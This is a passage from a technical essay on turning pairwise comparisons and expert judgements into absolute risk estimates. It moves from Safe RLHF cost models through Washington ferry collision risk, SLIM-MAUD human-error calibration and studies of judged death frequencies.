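Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that they can. Their example has two responses that annotators label safe. The first is very safe, and the example fixes its cost at −0.9. Annotators always judge the second slightly more harmful. If there are $N$ comparisons and $K$ safety labels, the parts of the penalty that involve the second response's cost, $C$, are

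$$N \ln(1 + e^{-(C + 0.9)}) + K \ln(1 + e^{C})$$

Raising $C$ reduces the first part, because it widens the gap between the responses, and increases the second, because it contradicts the labels. The best fit is where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{N}{1 + e^{C + 0.9}} = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

For $C = 0.1$, this gives $N/K \approx 1.95$, so about two comparisons per label are enough to give a response labeled safe a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, or two comparisons per response, and the ratio grows with more responses. Pandit and colleagues therefore call the problem structural.

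The arithmetic is right, but the formula in Safe RLHF counts the labels differently. Each comparison comes with a label for both responses, so $N$ comparisons include $N$ labels of the second response. With $N = K$, the balance is at $C = -0.45$, on the safe side of zero.

More responses would not change this. Suppose the highest-cost response among those labeled safe has a positive cost. Each comparison it wins against another safe response pushes its cost up with a slope of at most one half, since the other's cost is no higher. The label that accompanies the comparison pushes its cost down with a slope of more than one half, and comparisons with more harmful responses push it down further. Its cost must therefore keep falling until it is no longer positive. This argument assumes that the labels and comparisons agree and that each response has its own cost. A neural network can still misplace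 a safe response, for instance because the response shares vocabulary with unsafe ones.

The comparisons do distort the distance from the boundary. In the example, a cost of −0.45 implies a 39% chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe, although no annotator does.

### Training on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2,500 prompts and responses labeled safe or unsafe, rather than on comparisons. The model outputs the probability that a response is unsafe. Their labels count any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose. They also included harmless responses with alarming words, because they found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords. It gave a cost of 0.80, on the unsafe side, to a response that only advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. The new model gave that response a 5% probability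 of being unsafe.

They then had both cost models and human experts judge responses to 1,000 prompts:

| Responses written by | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Labels only | 786 | 714 |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's own | 94 | 86 |
| New method | Labels only | 898 | 842 |
| New method | Safe RLHF's own | 230 | 217 |

When either cost model judged a response safe, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time. But the older model also flagged at least 628 of the Safe RLHF responses that the experts considered safe. This is far worse than the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported on their own data. Part of the difference may come from the 1,000 prompts, which belong to the same collection that Pandit and colleagues built for their cost model. But the older model also did badly on XSTest, an outside benchmark that includes both dangerous prompts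 and harmless ones that sound dangerous. It scored 0.07 and 0.32 on the two sets of responses, while the newer model scored 0.91 and 0.96.

These results show that the older model's zero was in the wrong place for such prompts, but not that its ranking was wrong. If it had ranked all the responses correctly but scored them too high, a different cut-off would have solved the problem.

Human judges also compared responses from language models trained with the two methods, and found the new model's response less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. The new model's training also replaced the adjustable weight on harm with a fixed penalty, so the improvement may not come from the cost model. Pandit and colleagues leave that question to future work. Dai and colleagues had earlier found the opposite about labels. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, training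 reduced harm much less than when they used labels and comparisons together. The two studies used different data and training methods, so it is still unclear whether comparisons help or hinder.

### A boundary is not a scale of severity

A safety label puts a crude joke and instructions for making a nerve agent on the same side of zero. Their scores may differ, but, as with the toxicity classifier, the scores reflect how confidently annotators would apply the label. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels don't capture how severe a harm is, and suggest graded labels as an improvement. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, sorts responses by level of harm, but the levels still give only an order.

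Nguyen and colleagues make the simplification explicit by subtracting the same penalty from the helpfulness score of every unsafe response. With a penalty of 30, an insult with a helpfulness of 1 scores −29, and nerve agent instructions with a helpfulness of 3 score −27, so the instructions rank higher. Their practical method discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so it doesn't train on this order. In their tests, penalties between 5 and 50 gave different balances of helpfulness and safety, and 30 worked best. The penalty is a training setting and doesn't measure the harm of any response.

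A boundary alone is not enough, because real systems that block more unsafe responses also block more safe ones. In the film-review test, the guardrail accepted 147 fewer bad reviews than ordinary best-of-32 but rejected 474 more good ones, or about 3.2 good reviews for each bad one. That trade is worthwhile if accepting a bad answer does more than 3.2 times as much damage as rejecting a good one. A wrong drug dose would easily meet that condition and a gloomy film review might not, but both could have the same scores and thresholds.

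## From relative risk to absolute probability

An outside option lets developers find out whether people would accept an answer at all. A safety engineer usually needs a different absolute number, the probability of an accident in a given year. Comparisons between dangerous situations don't provide that number, so an analyst has to get it from accident records, but serious accidents are often too rare to produce many records.

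### Relative risk on the Washington State Ferries

In 1998 an independent safety panel hired consultants to assess the risks of Washington State's ferry system, the largest in the United States. The system had had only two collisions in 11 years, far too few to show how the risk depends on fog, wind and traffic, so the consultants questioned ferry captains and first mates. *A Bayesian Paired Comparison Approach for Relative Accident Probability Assessment* (Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed their answers to estimate how uncertain the results were.

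Their model gives the probability that an incident, such as an equipment failure, leads to a collision:

$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{incident}) = P_0\, e^{b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_{10}X_{10}}$$

Each $X$ describes one condition, such as visibility, wind speed or the distance to another vessel, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Each $b$ measures how much that condition matters, and $P_0$ is the probability of a collision when every condition is at its best. (Six further terms let the effect of one condition depend on another.) The sum in the exponent works like a Bradley-Terry score, and the logarithm of $P_0$ is the constant that comparisons leave free. When we divide the probability for one situation by the probability for another, $P_0$ cancels:

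$$\frac{P(\text{situation 2})}{P(\text{situation 1})} = e^{b \cdot (X_2 - X_1)}$$

If poor visibility adds 1.6 to the sum, a collision becomes about 5 times as likely ($e^{1.6} \approx 5$), whether $P_0$ is one in a hundred or one in a million.

Eight experts each answered 60 questions about a failure of a ferry's navigation equipment. One question described two situations in which a ferry was sailing between Seattle and Bainbridge Island in a 40-knot wind, with a naval vessel and a deep-draft ship both crossing its bow one to five miles away. Visibility was more than half a mile in the first and less than half a mile in the second. The experts marked the more dangerous situation and circled a number from 1 to 9 to show how many times more likely a collision would be. Using all the answers, Szwed and colleagues estimated that poor visibility made a collision 4.94 times as likely, with a 99%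 interval of 4.33 to 5.66.

Seven of the eight experts chose poor visibility as the more dangerous situation. A Bradley-Terry model would have used only that count, and would have estimated a strength ratio of 7 no matter how much more dangerous the seven thought poor visibility was. The ferry study could estimate a ratio of probabilities because the experts stated ratios.

The study used the Bradley-Terry model for one input, a scale of how much each type of vessel worries a ferry crew. Naval vessels ranked as the most worrying and the system's own large ferries as the least. Szwed and colleagues acknowledge that crews might have a motive to rate their own ferries as safe, although meeting another ferry is also routine for them. The experts' stated ratios then determined how strongly this scale affects the probability of a collision. These ratios could stretch or shrink the whole scale,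 but its relative spacing came from the paired comparisons.

### Two collisions in eleven years

To estimate $P_0$, an analyst chooses the value for which the model predicts the recorded number of collisions. The real calculation uses a simulation of ferry traffic, but a simplified example shows the principle. Suppose the ferries have 1,000 equipment failures a year, 900 in good visibility and 100 in poor visibility, and that poor visibility makes a collision 5 times as likely. The expected number of collisions per year is then

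$$900 \times P_0 + 100 \times 5P_0 = 1{,}400\,P_0$$

The anchor is the accident record, which shows two collisions in 11 years, or 0.18 a year. This makes $P_0$ about 0.00013, or 1 in 7,700.

But two collisions are weak evidence about the long-run rate. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is 0.022 to 0.66 collisions a year. The chance of two or more collisions in 11 years is 2.5% at the lower rate, and the chance of two or fewer is 2.5% at the higher rate.

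| Assumed collisions per year | Probability after a failure in good visibility | In poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (lower limit) | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.18 (recorded rate) | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.66 (upper limit) | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 430 |

The highest and lowest probabilities in each column differ by a factor of 30. By comparison, raising the relative risk from 4.33 to 5.66 would lower $P_0$ by only 9%. Questioning more captains would therefore hardly improve the absolute estimate. More accident data would improve it, but accumulating ten collisions would take 55 years at the recorded rate, and the interval would still span a factor of about 4. The ferries and their routes would probably have changed by then.

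Some decisions don't require $P_0$. In the example, equipment that removed the extra danger of poor visibility would prevent 400 out of every 1,400 collisions, or 29%, whatever the absolute rate. The state could use such percentages to choose between two safety measures with the same price. It would need the absolute rate to decide whether either is worth its price. If a collision costs $10 million, the equipment saves about $520,000 a year at the recorded rate, but it could save as little as $63,000 or as much as $1.9 million. Van Dorp similarly points out that an average accident probability of one in a million is not very informative if the true value could lie anywhere between one in ten billion and 90%.

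### Uncertainty missing from the narrow interval

The experts disagreed far more than an interval of 4.33 to 5.66 suggests. Their answers to the question about visibility were 5, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 3 and 0.5. The last answer means that poor visibility halves the risk, and the expert who gave it rated poor visibility as safer throughout the questionnaire. The geometric mean of the eight answers is 4.0, which can lie outside the published interval because the estimate uses all 60 questions. If we treat the eight answers as a sample of what ferry officers would say about this one question, the 99% interval for their typical answer runs from about 1.2 to 13.

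The published interval is narrower partly because the method treats all 480 answers as independent given the true effects. Averaging largely cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If every captain had heard the same exaggerated stories about fog, their answers would agree closely on a ratio that was too high, and the interval would be just as narrow. When Szwed and colleagues added the experts one at a time, the estimated precision of an answer rose for the first three and fell from the fourth onwards, as disagreement within the group grew. The questionnaire also capped answers at 9, so the two experts who circled 9 may have had a larger ratio in mind.

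The interval also appears too narrow for a mathematical reason. Szwed and colleagues estimate that a collision is between 31,142 and 36,749 times as likely in the worst possible conditions as in the best. The upper limit is only 18% above the lower one, compared with 31% for visibility alone, even though this ratio combines the uncertain effects of all ten conditions. Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix that records how precisely the answers determine the separate effects, and let $q$ list how much each condition changes. The paper calculates the precision of the combined effect as $q^{T}\Lambda q$, whereas the standard result is

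$$\frac{1}{q^{T}\Lambda^{-1}q}$$

If two independent effects each have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2, but the paper's formula gives 0.5. Applying the standard formula to the paper's published figures widens the interval for visibility to about 2.5 to 9.6.

The ratio of more than 31,000 between the worst and best conditions also depends heavily on the exponential model. No expert could state a ratio above 9, so the model produced this figure by multiplying many smaller effects. If the effects of bad conditions don't multiply this way, for instance because crews slow down when several things go wrong, the true ratio could be very different.

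### Calibration with two anchors

The ferry experts stated ratios, so the analyst had only to find the level, $P_0$. Bradley-Terry scores leave the unit open as well. A simple model that covers both unknowns is

$$\log_{10} p = a \times \text{score} + b$$

where $p$ is the probability of an accident, $a$ sets the unit and $b$ sets the level. Two unknowns require at least two anchors.

There is one special case in which Bradley-Terry scores already have the right unit. Suppose two valves fail at random, at constant rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The probability that the first fails before the second is

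$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with failure rates as strengths. If the data recorded which valve actually failed first in many such pairs, the strengths would be proportional to the failure rates, and one anchor would be enough. Engineers' opinions are a different kind of data. An engineer who knows that one valve fails twice as often as another will call it the riskier one every time, not two times out of three.

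Nuclear safety analysts developed a two-anchor method for human error, where failure data are scarce because operators may not report mistakes that could get them punished. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984), in *SLIM-MAUD*, describe it as the Success Likelihood Index Methodology. Judges first list the factors that affect a task and weight them by importance. In the report's example, an operator must diagnose the state of the plant and intervene after an emergency pump fails. Quality of information has a weight of 0.50, training 0.25, available time 0.15 and written procedures 0.10. The judges then rate the task on each factor from 0 to 100. If information rates 20 and everything else 40, the index is

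$$0.50 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 40 + 0.15 \times 40 + 0.10 \times 40 = 30$$

A higher index means that success is more likely, but an analyst still has to convert the index to a probability.

Suppose the judges also assess two tasks with known error rates. One has an index of 20 and fails 1 time in 10, and the other has an index of 40 and fails 1 time in 100. The logarithms of these probabilities are −1 and −2, so

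$$20a + b = -1, \qquad 40a + b = -2$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $a = -0.05$, and then $b = 0$. For the operator's task, the logarithm is −0.05 × 30, or −1.5, so the error probability is about 1 in 32.

(The report's general equation uses the probability of success instead of failure. With these anchors, that version would give a probability of 132% for a task with an index of 100. The report's formula for calibrating with judged probabilities uses failure, as in this example.)

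Calibration doesn't change the order of the tasks, and Embrey and colleagues note that designers who only want to compare two procedures can skip it. When designers need probabilities, the known tasks should depend on the same factors as the unknown ones, because the index for a routine valve check may not be comparable with the index for an emergency diagnosis. Embrey and colleagues also say that the evidence for a logarithmic relationship doesn't firmly establish it. Two known tasks can't test that relationship, because a straight line passes through any two points. With a third, analysts can check whether all three lie near one line, and with more they can fit the line by regression.

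### Extrapolating beyond the anchors

Tasks with known error rates are usually tasks that fail fairly often, since otherwise nobody would have enough data. The probabilities that matter most in a risk assessment are much lower, so analysts have to extend the line beyond the anchors. In the example, the estimate for a task with index $s$ is a weighted combination of the two known logarithms:

$$\log_{10} p(s) = \frac{40 - s}{20}\log_{10} p_{20} + \frac{s - 20}{20}\log_{10} p_{40}$$

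At an index of 30, both anchors have a weight of one half, so their errors partly average out. At 100, the weights are −3 and 4, so the errors grow. Suppose the errors in the two known error rates are independent, each with a standard error of a factor of 2. On a log scale, the standard error at 100 is then $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ times as large, so a factor of 2 becomes a factor of $2^5 = 32$.

| Index | Estimated error probability | Standard error (factor) | Error if one anchor is twice its true value and the other half (factor) |
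|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 32 | 1.6 | None |
| 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 32 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 32 | 128 |

Errors in the scores have a similar effect. If the second anchor's index should be 45 instead of 40, the line is less steep, and the estimate at 100 rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 16,000. Both calculations assume the straight line is correct all the way to 100, and the anchors are not enough to confirm this.

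Embrey and colleagues describe an alternative for rare events. Judges estimate the probability of failure under the worst conditions a real plant could have, which get an index of 0, and under the best, which get 100. Every real task then lies between the two anchors:

$$p = (p_{\text{best}})^{s/100} \times (p_{\text{worst}})^{1 - s/100}$$

If judges put the probability of error at 1 in 10 under the worst conditions and 1 in 100,000 under the best, a task halfway along the scale has an error probability of 1 in 1,000. If the true figure for the best conditions is ten times higher, the halfway estimate is too low by a factor of only 3.2. Using judged probabilities avoids extrapolating from records, but the judges now have to estimate extreme probabilities, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Embrey and colleagues cite evidence that experienced forecasters can judge the probabilities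 of weather events well, but acknowledge that probabilities in rare accidents are likely to be much more extreme.

### Testing judged ratios against death statistics

Van Dorp's slides list principles for using expert judgement from Roger Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). One of them, empirical control, requires that experts' probabilities be testable in principle against observations. Such testing is difficult for ferry collisions, but deaths in a large country are common enough to count by cause. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgements with American death statistics.

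The researchers chose 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. They formed 106 pairs, with true ratios of deaths ranging from 1.25:1 to about 100,000:1. For each pair, participants chose the likelier cause of death and estimated how many times likelier it was. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in the area.

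The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups could usually identify the more common cause of death when it was at least twice as common as the other, with some striking exceptions. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Asking more people from either group would have made this wrong answer look more certain.

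Among the larger ratios, the share of students who answered correctly barely changed with the size of the ratio. Motor vehicle accidents killed 22 times as many people as poisoning, and 95% of students chose correctly. Strokes killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, and 96% chose correctly. These shares imply Bradley-Terry score gaps of 2.9 and 3.2, although the second ratio is almost 5,000 times the first.

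Asking for ratios directly didn't solve the problem, since the students' typical estimates for these two pairs were 388 and 106. Across all pairs, multiplying the true ratio by 10 multiplied the students' typical estimate by only 3.7 and the League members' by 5. On the students' trend line, a true ratio of 100,000 to 1 corresponded to an estimate of about 1,000 to 1. Estimates also varied widely around this trend. The median student was wrong by an average factor of 22.5, and the median League member by 17.6.

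Despite these errors, the judgements were consistent. The students' typical estimates put accidents at 26.3 times as common as strokes, and strokes at 10.5 times as common as emphysema. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 276 for accidents to emphysema, close to the students' direct estimate of 269. The true ratio was 5.2. The two groups also made similar errors, so neither agreement between judges nor consistency within their answers was good evidence that the ratios were right. The narrow interval in the ferry study reflects the same agreement and consistency.

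Lichtenstein and colleagues connect some of the errors to how memorable or well publicised a cause is. A local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Explaining these sources of bias to new participants did not help. When asked to improve on earlier wrong estimates, participants who had received the explanation gave answers closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not.

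However, people don't always compress ratios. When other students estimated how often words appear in print, the trend line had almost exactly the right slope, and for numbers of people in different occupations it was only slightly too flat. The researchers suggest that people judge words better because they see so many of them. Ferry officers have extensive experience of fog and traffic, which is a reason to expect them to do better than students judging botulism, but they have seen very few collisions, which are what the questionnaire asked about. If they compressed ratios as the students did, their estimate of 5 for poor visibility would correspond to a true ratio of about 9.

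### How a known value moves the other estimates

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to estimate how many people die from each cause each year, and gave them one correct figure, rounded. One group learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other learned that electrocution killed 1,000. If the students had known the ratios between causes accurately, either figure would have been enough to work out the rest.

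Instead, the group given the larger figure gave higher typical estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its estimate for annual measles deaths was 331, the other group's was 85, and the true number was 5. For strokes, the estimates were 10,668 and 4,737, and the true number was 209,100. The researchers suggest that people start from the number they are given and don't adjust far enough. Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Heart disease killed about 150,000 times as many people as measles, but the estimates implied ratios of only 78 and 253.

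A second anchor could correct this compression if people compressed every cause in the same way. The last two columns of the table test this with data from the group that learned the electrocution figure. They apply the two-anchor method to the logarithms of that group's estimates, first with electrocution and motor vehicle accidents as anchors, and then with measles and heart disease.

| Cause of death | True annual deaths | Students' estimate | Calibrated on electrocution and motor vehicles | Calibrated on measles and heart disease |
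|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 5 | 85 | 63 | Anchor |
| Electrocution | 1,025 | 1,000 (given) | Anchor | 1,000 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | 33,884 | Anchor | 2.0 million |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 4,737 | 6,000 | 28,500 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 21,503 | 33,000 | Anchor |

With the first pair of anchors, the estimate for measles is 13 times too high and the estimate for heart disease is 22 times too low. With the second pair, the estimate for electrocution is almost exactly right, but the estimate for motor vehicle accidents is 35 times too high. Neither pair can correct the students' belief that motor vehicle accidents kill more people than heart disease, because any calibration that rises with the estimates preserves their order.

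A regression on many known causes would depend less on which ones the analyst chose. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest it may be the best way to correct the general compression. The errors specific to each cause would remain. Lichtenstein and colleagues also cite Selvidge's proposal that people place an unfamiliar risk among familiar events with known frequencies. This replaces one long extrapolation with several short comparisons, but people must already rank the familiar events correctly.
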